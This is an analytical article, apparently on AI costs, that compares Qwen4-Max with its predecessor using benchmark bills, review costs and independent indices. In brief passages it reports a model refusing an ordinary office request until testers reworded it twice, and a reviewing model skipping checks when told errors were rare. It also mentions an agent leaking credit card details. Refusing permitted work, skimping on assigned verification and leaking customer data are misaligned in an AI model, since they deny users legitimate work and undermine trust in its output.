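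The model with the lower cost per success isn't always the better buy. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gives the cost of running 75 healthcare tasks with two of Anthropic's models. Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 of them for $136.15, or $3.58 per success, and Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $353.89, or $8.23 per success. The five extra successes cost about $44 each. If a specialist would charge $100 to do each of those tasks by hand, the more expensive model saves money. There is no such trade-off between Qwen4-Max and its predecessor on Work360, because Qwen4-Max both cost less and scored higher.

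### Checking and repair

A more serious objection is that a person usually has to check the work, and cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of checking. If checking costs 50 yuan per task, the total cost per task falls 20 percent, from 76.58 yuan to 61.16. The table shows how quickly the percentage saving shrinks as checking becomes more expensive.

| Assumed review cost per task (yuan) | Total with Qwen3.8-Max | Total with Qwen4-Max | Fall |
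|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 26.58 | 11.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 36.58 | 21.16 | 42% |
| 50 | 76.58 | 61.16 | 20% |
| 200 | 226.58 | 211.16 | 7% |

Fifty yuan may be too low for complex professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks OpenAI released, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, at a cost of $361. Another expert took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version, at a cost of $86.

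GPT-5 alone cost 1/474 as much as the expert. The researchers also calculated the cost of having an expert review each result and redo the task whenever the model's version wasn't better than the human one. With one attempt by the model, this process was 1.18 times cheaper than using an expert alone. With repeated attempts, it was 1.63 times cheaper. With the older GPT-4o, the process cost more than using an expert alone.

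The same calculation gives a rough idea of what the Qwen upgrade might be worth. The table combines Work360's bills in dollars with GDPval's costs for review and expert work, and again treats the Work360 scores as success rates.

| Cost per task | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model bill | $4.43 | $1.67 |
| Expert review | $86.00 | $86.00 |
| Expert redoes failed tasks | $188.66 | $170.79 |
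| Total | $279.09 | $258.46 |

The total falls by about 7 percent, or $20.63. The five-point gain in the success rate accounts for $17.87 of that, and the widely reported price cut for only $2.76. The higher success rate saves more because this work is so expensive to check and redo.

These figures probably overstate the cost of repair. When other experts looked at GPT-5's losing entries, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and nobody needs to redo such work from scratch. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculated GDPval's time savings for a range of repair times. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 made the work 1.12 times faster if losing entries needed a full redo, and 3.56 times faster if they needed no repair after review.

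Other evidence suggests that human time makes up most of a task's cost. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared experts working with and without AI on the GDPval tasks. Those with AI spent about 23 percent less time, even counting the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI, found that human attention and judgment had become the bottleneck.

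A better model might reduce the checking too, but probably not by much in this case. In Lijo's mathematical model of a careful reviewer, checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, cutting the error rate to a tenth saves about 11.5 minutes per task, while a drop from 52 to 47 percent, as the Work360 scores would imply, saves about 30 seconds.

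Another model could do the checking for less. Lijo tested this with short financial briefs, some with a deliberately wrong figure. When the reviewing model was told that 30 percent of the briefs had an error, it caught every error. When it was told that the rate was 3 percent, it mostly skipped the checks, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A buyer who relies on automatic review therefore needs to know how often the first model fails.

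The buyer still spends 15.42 yuan less on tokens per task in every row of the first table, so a company that runs 10,000 such tasks a month saves about 154,000 yuan. GDPval's comparison also leaves out the cost of people reviewing one another's work. For some tasks, such as code with good automatic tests, checking costs little, and the total still falls by close to 58 percent.

### When the average falls but most tasks cost more

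In the earlier ten-task example, the average cost fell even though nine of the tasks were no cheaper. The average can fall just as far when most tasks become more expensive, as in this second invented example, which matches Alibaba's averages in yuan.

| Cost in yuan | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each of eight short tasks | 6.00 | 7.00 | +17% |
| Each of two long tasks | 108.90 | 27.80 | −74% |
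| Average of all ten | 26.58 | 11.16 | −58% |

The two long tasks account for 82 percent of the old bill, so they determine most of the result. Averaging the ten tasks' percentage changes with equal weight gives a fall of less than 2 percent. Lijo makes the same distinction for claims about time saved, and shows that one kind of average can indicate a saving while the other indicates a loss.

Agent costs vary widely. In tests by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive software problem used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. When a model tried the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in some cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

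For a company whose work resembles the test, the average is still the right figure for a budget. Multiplying it by the number of tasks gives the total bill, including the expensive outliers that a median would leave out. But the average can mislead a company with a different mix of tasks. In the example, a company with only short tasks would pay 17 percent more after switching to the new model.

Reporting the 95th percentile of cost alongside the median would help both kinds of buyer. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers report both statistics for the time agents take, along with the cost per successful completion.

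### Other buyers, other bills

Buyers also differ in how they instruct an agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token spending by 29.7 percent. Employees in a hurry may write shorter, less careful instructions than those in a vendor's test.

Most tests also use separate tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, point out that developers use coding agents to build and maintain large projects over time. An agent on such a project can incur the same costs repeatedly. A controller that learned from earlier tasks cut token costs by 18.4 to 30.9 percent, with about the same success rate. A company using a similar controller could pay less than a test of separate tasks would suggest.

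The choice of agent software can affect cost as much as the choice of model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran a set of web tasks with two agent programs. One cost $171 and the other $1,577, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points. But the programs used different models, which may explain much of the gap in cost. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, cite a comparison by Vanamo, who kept the model and the coding task the same and found that costs differed about 2.5-fold between agent programs. The cost per task on Work360 fell 2.4-fold, from 26.58 yuan to 11.16, so a change of software could save a buyer as much as the new model does, or cancel the saving.

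What buyers pay also depends on how much of their input is read from the cache. Cached text accounted for about 80 percent of the bill in Weinberger and Hozez's tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table shows what two buyers would pay per million input tokens at Alibaba's international prices with implicit caching.

| Share of input from cache | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Fall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
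| 90% | $0.43 | $0.22 | 49% |
| 50% | $1.13 | $0.79 | 30% |

With Qwen4-Max, the second buyer pays 3.6 times as much as the first for the same amount of input.

Spending varies widely even inside one company. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, for five weeks. Among weeks in which engineers saved similar numbers of changes to the company's code, the heavy spenders (at the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the light ones (at the 10th). The number of changes is a crude measure of work, and engineers also used agents for research and planning. Still, because spending depends so much on people's habits, an average from another company's test is a poor guide to what a company will pay.

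Many of these differences affect the size of the bill more than they affect the percentage fall, and a buyer can roughly estimate the bill from a small trial. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a single 11-cent run was enough to predict the cost of other runs of the same task with a typical error of 36 percent, compared with 161 percent without that run.

### Waiting, fees and undetected errors

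Cost per task doesn't include the time people spend waiting, so it may understate the benefit of switching to Qwen4-Max. 钛媒体's *千问办公换上Qwen4，WorkBuddy慌不慌？* describes a test of Alibaba's office agent, first with Qwen3.8-Max and then with the preview of Qwen4-Max. The new model wrote a research report in 11 minutes, while the old one took nearly two hours.

But the new model refused the request at first, and the testers had to reword it twice. When they asked for a marketing plan for a snack brand, the new model suggested hiring a performer who had already signed with a competitor, a conflict the old model had identified and avoided. The testers caught the mistake, but the token bill doesn't include the time spent checking for such errors. This was an informal comparison on a handful of tasks, so it is weak evidence of which model makes more mistakes overall.

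Users also pay fees for software and tools. The team version of the office agent costs 198 yuan per person per month. For an employee who gives it 20 tasks a month, that is 9.90 yuan per task, almost as much as an average Work360 attempt with Qwen4-Max. The fee does include credits for some model use. Published test costs often leave out such items. The HealthAgentBench figures, for example, exclude infrastructure, the models that grade the answers, and discarded attempts.

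Switching models can also be expensive. If a company spends 20,000 yuan adapting its software and testing the new model, and then saves 15.42 yuan per task, it needs to run about 1,300 tasks to recover the money. That may take a large company a day and a small one a year.

Undetected errors can cost far more than any of this. Lijo proposes calculating a break-even defect cost by dividing the saving per task by the increase in undetected errors per task. Lijo measures the saving in minutes, but the same calculation works with money. If Qwen4-Max let through one more undetected error in every 100 tasks than Qwen3.8-Max, the 15.42 yuan saved per task would be lost once each extra error cost more than 1,542 yuan to fix. A wrong figure in a contract could easily cost that much. If the new model makes fewer such errors, as its higher score might suggest, the buyer gains more than the saving on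 the model bill.

A score doesn't measure how much harm failures cause, because it may be the same for a harmless failure and a disastrous one. Kapoor and colleagues note that some web tests give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. In GDPval, experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning that using the result would have been harmful or dangerously wrong. GDPval's cost calculation leaves out the damage from such mistakes.

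### The vendor's choice of test

Alibaba chose the tasks, the older model and the settings for its comparison. Recent research shows how much such choices can matter.

Developers often change the tests they report. Dong and colleagues examined 57 documents that seven AI companies published with their flagship models between 2024 and 2026. In a typical document, only about a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship. For the rest, the test, its version, the selection of tasks or the agent software had changed. Companies can have good reasons for these changes, such as old tests becoming too easy or their answers leaking into training data, but the changes also let companies choose flattering results. Alibaba did at least report both flagships' results on the same test.

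Test settings, such as the prompt, can change a score as much as a new model does. In GDPval, OpenAI added instructions telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them. The share of comparisons in which experts preferred its work then rose by 5 percentage points. For comparison, Qwen4-Max leads Qwen3.8-Max by 4.95 points on Work360.

The reasoning setting affects cost in a similar way. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, test and agent software. In 21 of them, higher effort left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. A vendor could therefore run its old model at a needlessly high setting, which would raise the cost without improving the score. There is no evidence that Alibaba did this, though the launch reports don't give its settings.

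Headline cost figures for the same test can also differ widely depending on what they include. According to Lijo, OpenAI said when it announced GDPval that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. In OpenAI's accompanying paper, GPT-5's cost advantage was 1.18 to 1.63 times once review and repair were included.

GDPval is also a good reason not to dismiss vendors' tests altogether. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first. OpenAI published the instructions and files for 220 tasks, so Zeinali and colleagues could run other models on them a year later. Outsiders can't yet do the same with Work360.

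### What a price list can't show

Cost per task has gaps, but it reflects token use, which a price list can't. Bai and colleagues found that two of their eight models used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The difference remained on the problems that every model solved, so it wasn't only because some models attempted harder work.

Cost per task also reveals when an apparent saving raises the bill. Weinberger and Hozez, who work for the software company PointFive, tested a tool that shortens the text an agent receives from other programs. The tool removed 38.4 percent of the tokens in that text, but the average bill rose by 6.8 percent. The shortened text sometimes lacked details the agent needed, so the agent took extra steps to recover them. Each extra step sent the whole history again.

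A model with a higher price per token can even cost less to run. Dong and colleagues compared four leading agents whose scores on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench were too close to separate. Their median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token.

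## Whether the fall appears in tests Alibaba did not run

Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the Intelligence Index, measured a larger fall than Alibaba did. 一水, writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI the day after the launch, reported these figures from its tests:

| Measure | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intelligence Index score | 34 | 43 | +9 points |
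| Cost per task | $10.02 | $3.27 | −67% |
| Output tokens per task | 171,000 | 105,000 | −39% |

The comparable fall on Work360, also in dollars, was 62 percent. Artificial Analysis' own page on the older model, *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, confirms the starting score of 34 and cost of $10.03. The label 0902 refers to a September release of the model, which Alibaba launched in August. Schock reports the same two costs as 一水 and checked both scores on the firm's overview page.

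### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

Artificial Analysis puts each model through nine tests. For each test it works out the model bill from the prices of input, cache hits, cache writes, reasoning and answers, and divides the bill by the number of tasks. It then averages the nine results, using the same weights as for the index score:

**cost per task = sum over the nine tests of (weight × bill for the test ÷ number of tasks in the test)**

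Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and task counts in its description of version 5.0 of the index.

| Test | Type of work | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AA-Briefcase | Office work that ends in finished files | 91 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 657 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
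| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a command line | 70 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The weights matter because a factual question may cost a cent or two and a long agent task several dollars. Suppose each of the 3,000 factual questions costs two cents and each of the 91 office tasks costs $10. The average over all 3,091 tasks is then 31 cents, but weighting the two tests equally, as the index does, gives an average of $5.01.

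The weighting has a similar effect on the real figures. Qwen3.8-Max produced 151 million output tokens over the whole index, in about 6,250 attempts, because Artificial Analysis repeats some tests three or five times. The plain average is about 24,000 output tokens per attempt, while the weighted average is 171,000. The $10.02 therefore mostly reflects long agent tasks. Models use tools in six of the nine tests, and those six carry 70 percent of the weight.

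Artificial Analysis lists an 88 percent discount for cache hits on Qwen3.8-Max, which matches Alibaba's price for implicit caching. Developers who used explicit caching already paid less for hits on the old model, so using the implicit price probably makes the fall look larger than it was for them.

The index is still better evidence than Work360 in several respects. Anyone can see which tests it contains and how much each one counts. According to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), 60 percent of the index has private questions or held-out answers, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the test. Artificial Analysis also runs some of the agent tests, including FrontierCode, in its own agent program, Stirrup, so a change of software is unlikely to explain the saving on those tests.

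### A different index in August

In August, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the Intelligence Index and cost $1.13 per task, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. By November it scored 34 and cost about nine times as much per task, although its input and output prices had not changed.

The main reason is probably that Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. The August version, 4.1.1, appears on *Qwen3.8 27B*, the firm's page about a smaller Qwen model. That version included GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions) and SciCode (a test of scientific programming). Version 5, which the firm launched on 27 October, includes neither and has harder and longer agent tasks. The September release of Qwen3.8-Max may also have used more tokens than the August one, so the new tests may not account for the whole increase.

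The choice of tests can thus change the cost per task more than the switch from Qwen3.8-Max to Qwen4-Max did. The $10.02 and $3.27 figures are comparable because both come from version 5. A reader who compared the August figure of $1.13 with the November figure of $3.27 would wrongly conclude that the new model costs almost three times as much per task as the old one.

Artificial Analysis has also made smaller revisions, such as replacing Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 4.1 in version 5.0.2. Qwen3.8-Max costs $10.03 per task on that version, one cent more than 一水 reported, so the revision seems to make little difference to the model's cost.

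Qwen3.8-Max was also an unusually expensive starting point. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' own test of work-related tasks, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. It also used 15 times as many input tokens. Although it scored much higher than Qwen3.7-Max on that test, part of what customers save with Qwen4-Max may only undo the increase they paid for in August.

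### Qwen4-Max against its rivals

A model can be 67 percent cheaper than its predecessor and still cost more than its competitors. The table combines the scores and costs that Artificial Analysis has published for version 5 with those that 一水 reported. "Max" and "low" are levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 |
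| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| MiniMax-M4 | 47 | $1.74 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $3.68 |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | $3.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (0902) | 34 | $10.02 |

Qwen3.8-Max cost about as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort but scored 24 points lower. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scored one point higher than Qwen3.8-Max for less than a tenth of the cost, even though Anthropic charges far more per token than Alibaba.

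Qwen4-Max compares much better, but several models still score higher and cost less. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was already available when Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, scored 12 points higher and cost 61 percent less per task. The closest Chinese rival at the time was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the choice between them as a trade-off, since Qwen4-Max costs about 11 percent less but scores three points lower.

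MiniMax-M4, from the Chinese company MiniMax, came out in December. It scores four points more than Qwen4-Max and costs 47 percent less. According to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*, the model took in 13.9 billion tokens and produced 143 million over the whole index. That is only about 5 percent fewer of each than Qwen3.8-Max, yet its cost per task is 83 percent lower. MiniMax charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, with a 94 percent discount on cache hits, which brings their price to about 5 cents per million. On long agent tasks, such a low cache price can offset heavy token use.

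A second firm, Vals AI, found a similar gap between Qwen4-Max and an American model. Vals tests models on professional work in fields such as finance and law, and combines the results in its Vals Index. Qwen4-Max scored 63.20 percent at a cost of $9.33 per test, according to the results card that TecStudio reproduced. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 66.06 percent at $3.18 per test, about a third of the cost. Qwen4-Max was the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Vals Index, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 62.52 percent, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Qwen4-Max on Artificial Analysis' index.

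Vals supports Alibaba's claim of better quality, since the older Qwen3.8-Max (0902) scored lower, at 59.05 percent. It doesn't provide a second measurement of the fall in cost, because its *Qwen 3.8 Max* lists only token prices for that model, not a cost per task.

Cost differences between rival models also depend heavily on the task. 一水 describes a user who asked Qwen4-Max and Claude Opus 5.5 to rebuild a scene from *Toy Story* out of small 3D blocks. The user's bill for Qwen4-Max was about one eleventh of that for Opus 5.5. On Artificial Analysis' index, Qwen4-Max costs about a third as much as Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

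### Time per task

Artificial Analysis calculated that Qwen3.8-Max takes 43.3 minutes per task, against a median of 11.7 minutes for comparable models. It divides a model's output tokens per task by its output speed, including the wait before the first token. Qwen3.8-Max produced 171,000 tokens per task at 66 tokens per second, or about 43 minutes.

The same formula gives an estimate for Qwen4-Max. At the old model's speed, 105,000 tokens would take 26.5 minutes. At 100 tokens per second, the speed Alibaba said it had exceeded by the end of November, they would take 17.5 minutes. MiniMax-M4 takes 16.9. The estimate assumes that Alibaba's figure is the speed over a whole request, which is usually lower than the speed once the model has started writing.

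Vals also recorded a fall, from 213 minutes with the August release of Qwen3.8-Max to about 65 minutes with Qwen4-Max. Some of the fall may come from the September release or from changes to the Vals Index.

### Leiphone's financial analysis test

The Chinese technology site Leiphone examined the finished files a buyer receives for the money, which none of these averages shows, in *阿里的 Qwen4-Max 能当我们的炒股搭子吗？* (2026), published on 1 December. Leiphone's editors wrote five questions for four Chinese models: Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They based the questions on an Alibaba demonstration in which Qwen4-Max analysed derivatives on a Chinese share index.

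The design was careful for a magazine test. Every model ran in the same open-source agent program, OpenCode, on the same computer, and could read and write only in its own folder. The editors used each company's official API and default reasoning effort. All the models had the same financial data tools and the same market data, which the editors froze after the close on 16 November. They ran Qwen4-Max a second time at Xhigh, the effort Alibaba used for its published scores.

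One question asked for an analysis of share-index futures. Each model had to deliver a spreadsheet that calculated its results with formulas, a presentation of five to eight pages with editable charts, and a written explanation of why the futures traded below the index. All five runs delivered all three and got the main figures right.

When the editors opened the five spreadsheets in Excel and recalculated them, four showed "#NAME?" in cells for volatility, a measure of how much prices swing. Excel displays this error when it doesn't recognise a name in a formula. Only the spreadsheet from Qwen4-Max at its default effort had no errors, and it had used an older function for the calculation. The Xhigh version had the error even though it contained 9,247 formulas and no typed-in results. A question written for ordinary investors produced a similar pattern.

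Qwen4-Max cost 30.5 yuan for four questions, nearly nine times as much as DeepSeek. One of the questions was about the toy company Pop Mart, and the editors were still checking some of the results for it by hand when they published. Kimi was the slowest and most expensive model.

DeepSeek cost about 7 yuan less per question than Qwen4-Max. If an analyst costs 100 yuan an hour and needs five minutes to find and repair the broken cells, the repair costs more than 8 yuan, which cancels the saving. If a script can fix the same fault in every file, DeepSeek is still much cheaper. The grading rule matters just as much, because four of these five runs would fail a test that required a spreadsheet without errors, but all five would pass one that gave marks for correct figures.

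A handful of questions is too few to show which model is the best value for financial work. Which file opened cleanly depended on a single choice of spreadsheet function, and another run might have gone differently. The cost of repeated runs can also differ about twofold, as it did in tests by Bai and colleagues. A ninefold gap is less likely to be due to chance, especially because DeepSeek's prices are so low.

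Larger tests also show wide differences in cost between models of similar ability. Leiphone cites Vals' Finance Agent test, which has 449 private questions about American companies' filings and gives no marks for any answer that gets a key figure wrong. The same four models scored between 61.49 and 66.68 percent, and Qwen4-Max scored highest, but their costs ranged from $0.47 to $2.29 per question.

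Leiphone did not run Qwen3.8-Max, so its test can't show whether the cost fell. It does offer a rough check on the costs Alibaba reported. Qwen4-Max cost an average of 7.6 yuan per question, in the same range as Alibaba's reported average of 11.16 yuan per Work360 task.

### Why these results do not reproduce Work360

Artificial Analysis has confirmed that Qwen4-Max costs far less per task than Qwen3.8-Max on a broad set of agent tasks and scores higher. It ran different tasks from Alibaba, so it has not checked Alibaba's figures of 58 and 62 percent. Knowledge work, the category closest to Work360, makes up only a quarter of its index. Another quarter consists of factual and academic questions that models answer without tools.

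Coding and science make up the other half of the index, which may help explain why Artificial Analysis found a larger fall. Alibaba's own token saving at Xhigh was about twice as large on Terminal-Bench as on Work360. If Qwen4-Max saves most on command-line work, an index with two Terminal-Bench tests will show a bigger saving than a test of general professional tasks. Artificial Analysis found a 39 percent cut in output tokens, which is between Alibaba's two figures.

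The Intelligence Index is also mainly in English, and Chinese text splits into tokens differently, so a company that works in Chinese may get a different result even on similar work.

Another of Alibaba's claims has been checked more closely. Alibaba reported that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Schock gives an independent result of 48 percent. Outsiders could make that comparison because Terminal-Bench's tasks are public.

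## How much of the fall comes from prices and how much from fewer tokens

Lower prices account for more of the fall in cost per task on Work360 than lower token use does. They account for about 56 percent of the dollar savings if Alibaba ran the test at High effort and about 71 percent if it used Xhigh. These are estimates because Alibaba published the two bills and the token savings but not the mix of tokens behind them. The split matters to buyers because the two savings benefit different kinds of work and because Alibaba can reverse a price cut at any time.

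### Splitting the Work360 bill

A model bill is the number of tokens multiplied by their average price, so the change in cost per task is the product of two ratios:

**cost ratio = token ratio × price ratio**

Each ratio is the new figure divided by the old one. The cost ratio on Work360 is $1.67 ÷ $4.43, or 0.377. 杨 reports 24 percent fewer tokens at Xhigh and 35 percent fewer at High, so the token ratios are 0.76 and 0.65. The calculation assumes that input, cache hits and output all fell by the same proportion.

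Alibaba cut its international input and output prices by 25 percent. Together with the token savings, that would have lowered the cost per task by 43 percent at Xhigh (1 − 0.75 × 0.76) or 51 percent at High, which doesn't fully explain the actual fall of 62 percent.

Cheaper cache hits probably supply the rest. The price of an implicit hit fell by 70 percent, so if *s* is the share of the old bill spent on hits:

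**price ratio = 0.75 × (1 − s) + 0.30 × s = 0.75 − 0.45s**

At Xhigh, the price ratio has to be 0.377 ÷ 0.76, or 0.496, which makes *s* about 56 percent. At High, the price ratio is 0.58 and *s* is about 38 percent. Both shares are plausible for agent work. A 56 percent share means the average task with Qwen3.8-Max read about 10 million tokens from the cache, roughly as many as the 100-step agent in the earlier example.

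The table applies the same method to the Intelligence Index, where 一水 reports a 39 percent fall in output tokens.

| | Work360, Xhigh | Work360, High | Intelligence Index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old cost per task | $4.43 | $4.43 | $10.02 |
| If only token use had changed | $3.37 | $2.88 | $6.15 |
| If only prices had changed | $2.20 | $2.57 | $5.33 |
| New cost per task | $1.67 | $1.67 | $3.27 |
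| Share of old bill spent on cache hits | 56% | 38% | 49% |
| Share of the fall due to prices | 71% | 56% | 56% |

The last row is an average because the saving from each cause depends on which one is counted first. At Xhigh, the price cuts save $2.23 on the old number of tokens but only $1.70 on the new, smaller number.

In Beijing, where Alibaba cut prices less, the price cuts account for about 68 percent of the fall at Xhigh and 50 percent at High. The yuan bills also imply almost the same spending on cache hits as the dollar bills. This match doesn't confirm the result, because the old yuan price for a hit was estimated from those bills.

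It is unclear which Work360 column to use. 一水 mentions the 35 percent token saving at High alongside the fall in cost, which suggests that the bills may also come from High, but doesn't say so directly.

### What "tokens" might mean

Neither 杨 nor 박 says whether Alibaba's token savings cover all tokens or only output. If they cover only output, input may have fallen by more. If the 100-step agent finished in 76 steps, for example, its output would fall by 24 percent but its input would fall by 41 percent, because the steps it no longer needs are the ones with the longest histories. Lower token use would then explain more of the fall in cost per task, and lower prices would explain less.

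If, on the other hand, the savings apply only at equal performance and Qwen4-Max used extra tokens to reach its higher score, the actual token saving was smaller and more of the fall in cost came from prices.

Alibaba could also have used explicit caching, where the hit price fell by only 56 percent. Hits would then have to make up 82 percent of the old bill at Xhigh, or 55 percent at High. The 82 percent is hard to believe, since even the 100-step agent would spend only 69 percent of its bill on explicit hits. The caching mode doesn't affect the split between prices and tokens, which depends only on the two bills and the token saving.

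### Input makes up most of the bill

The Intelligence Index figures show the split between input and output costs more clearly, because they include the number of output tokens per task. Multiplying that number by the output price gives the cost of output, and the rest of the cost per task is input, including cache hits.

| Cost per task | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Output | $1.03 | $0.47 | −54% |
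| Input | $8.99 | $2.80 | −69% |
| Total | $10.02 | $3.27 | −67% |

Input accounts for $6.20 of the $6.75 saved, so a buyer who compared only output prices and reply lengths would miss more than nine-tenths of the saving.

These figures also allow a rough test of the assumption that all types of token fell equally. Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.8-Max took in 14.6 billion tokens over the whole index and produced 151 million, a ratio of 97 to 1. At that ratio, a task with 171,000 output tokens has about 16.5 million input tokens. Those input tokens cost $8.99, or about 54 cents per million on average, which is what a buyer would pay if 83 percent of the input came from the cache.

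Cache hits would then make up about 34 percent of the old bill, not 49 percent. To reach the new bill of $3.27 with the same cache share, Qwen4-Max would need about 46 percent fewer input tokens, compared with 39 percent fewer output tokens. One would expect a model that takes fewer steps to reduce input more than output. On these numbers, lower prices account for about 46 percent of the fall in cost, and fewer tokens account for the other 54 percent.

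The test is rough because the 97 to 1 ratio comes from unweighted totals, while the cost per task gives long agent tasks more weight. Still, both calculations suggest that lower prices and fewer tokens each account for about half of the saving on the index.

### Three buyers with the same price list

Buyers with different work can save very different amounts. The table compares three hypothetical tasks at international prices with implicit caching:

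- **Agent run:** The 100-step agent sends 10.9 million input tokens, 98 percent of them cache hits, and produces 50,000 output tokens.
- **Document summary:** The buyer sends a 100,000-token document once and gets back 2,000 tokens, including reasoning.
- **Hard question:** The buyer sends 200 tokens, and the model produces 10,000, nearly all of them reasoning.

| Task | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max, same tokens | Fall | Qwen4-Max, 24% token saving | Fall |
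|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent run | $3.39 | $1.34 | 60% | $1.02 | 70% |
| Document summary | $0.212 | $0.159 | 25% | $0.157 | 26% |
| Hard question | $0.060 | $0.045 | 25% | $0.035 | 43% |

The agent's bill falls by 60 percent even if the new model uses as many tokens as the old one, because cache hits made up most of the old bill. A developer who already used explicit caching for this agent would save less, about 46 percent, because they were already paying less for hits.

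Cheaper cache hits and the token saving do little to lower the cost of the document summary. The buyer sends the document only once, so there is no cached text to reuse. The model can shorten its reasoning and answer but not the document, which makes up 94 percent of the bill.

The hard question gets no cache hits either, because Alibaba Cloud only caches prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. But output makes up almost the whole bill, so this buyer gets nearly the full benefit of any cut in reasoning tokens. If the question involved programming and the model used 48 percent fewer tokens, as Alibaba reports for Terminal-Bench at Xhigh, the bill would fall by 61 percent without caching.

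In Beijing, if the number of tokens stays the same, the cost per task falls by about 56 percent for the agent and 17 percent for each of the other two tasks. The old hit price there is an estimate. A Beijing company that only summarises documents therefore gets less than a third of the saving that Alibaba announced.

### Why Qwen4-Max may be cheaper to run

Alibaba doesn't publish what it spends to serve its models, so any link between Qwen4-Max's design and its prices is an inference, though the design gives reasons to expect lower costs.

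Both flagships use a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Alibaba gives 95 billion active parameters for Qwen3.8-Max, out of 2.4 trillion, and 박 gives 71 billion for Qwen4-Max. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so the old model needs about 190 billion operations per token and the new one about 142 billion. This 25 percent reduction happens to equal the cut in international input and output prices.

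The total cost of serving a token may not have fallen by that much. The hardware still must hold all 2.4 trillion parameters in memory, since the next token may need a different set of experts. Qwen4-Max also adds a 328-billion-parameter table of short token sequences, which increases the parameter count by about 14 percent. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, a profile of a smaller model that previews the Qwen4 design, explains that such a table uses memory but adds little arithmetic, because the model looks up entries instead of computing them.

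The reduction in computation doesn't seem to have lowered quality. According to 박, Alibaba compared how well the two models predicted text after their initial training in four areas, including code and general knowledge. Qwen4-Max predicted the text better, using about 5 to 13 percent fewer bits to encode each byte.

Long histories are expensive for a different reason. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Ordinary attention reads stored results for the whole history at every new token, so the work per token grows as the history gets longer. Three out of every four layers in Qwen4-Max instead use Gated DeltaNet, which compresses the history into a memory of fixed size.

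Gated DeltaNet can't explain much of the difference between the two flagships, though, because Qwen3.8-Max already used it in the same proportion of layers. Alibaba changed the fourth layer, which can still look up individual tokens that the compressed memory may have lost. In Qwen3.8-Max, this layer read the entire history. In Qwen4-Max, it uses sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer selects the blocks of text that seem most relevant and the layer reads only those.

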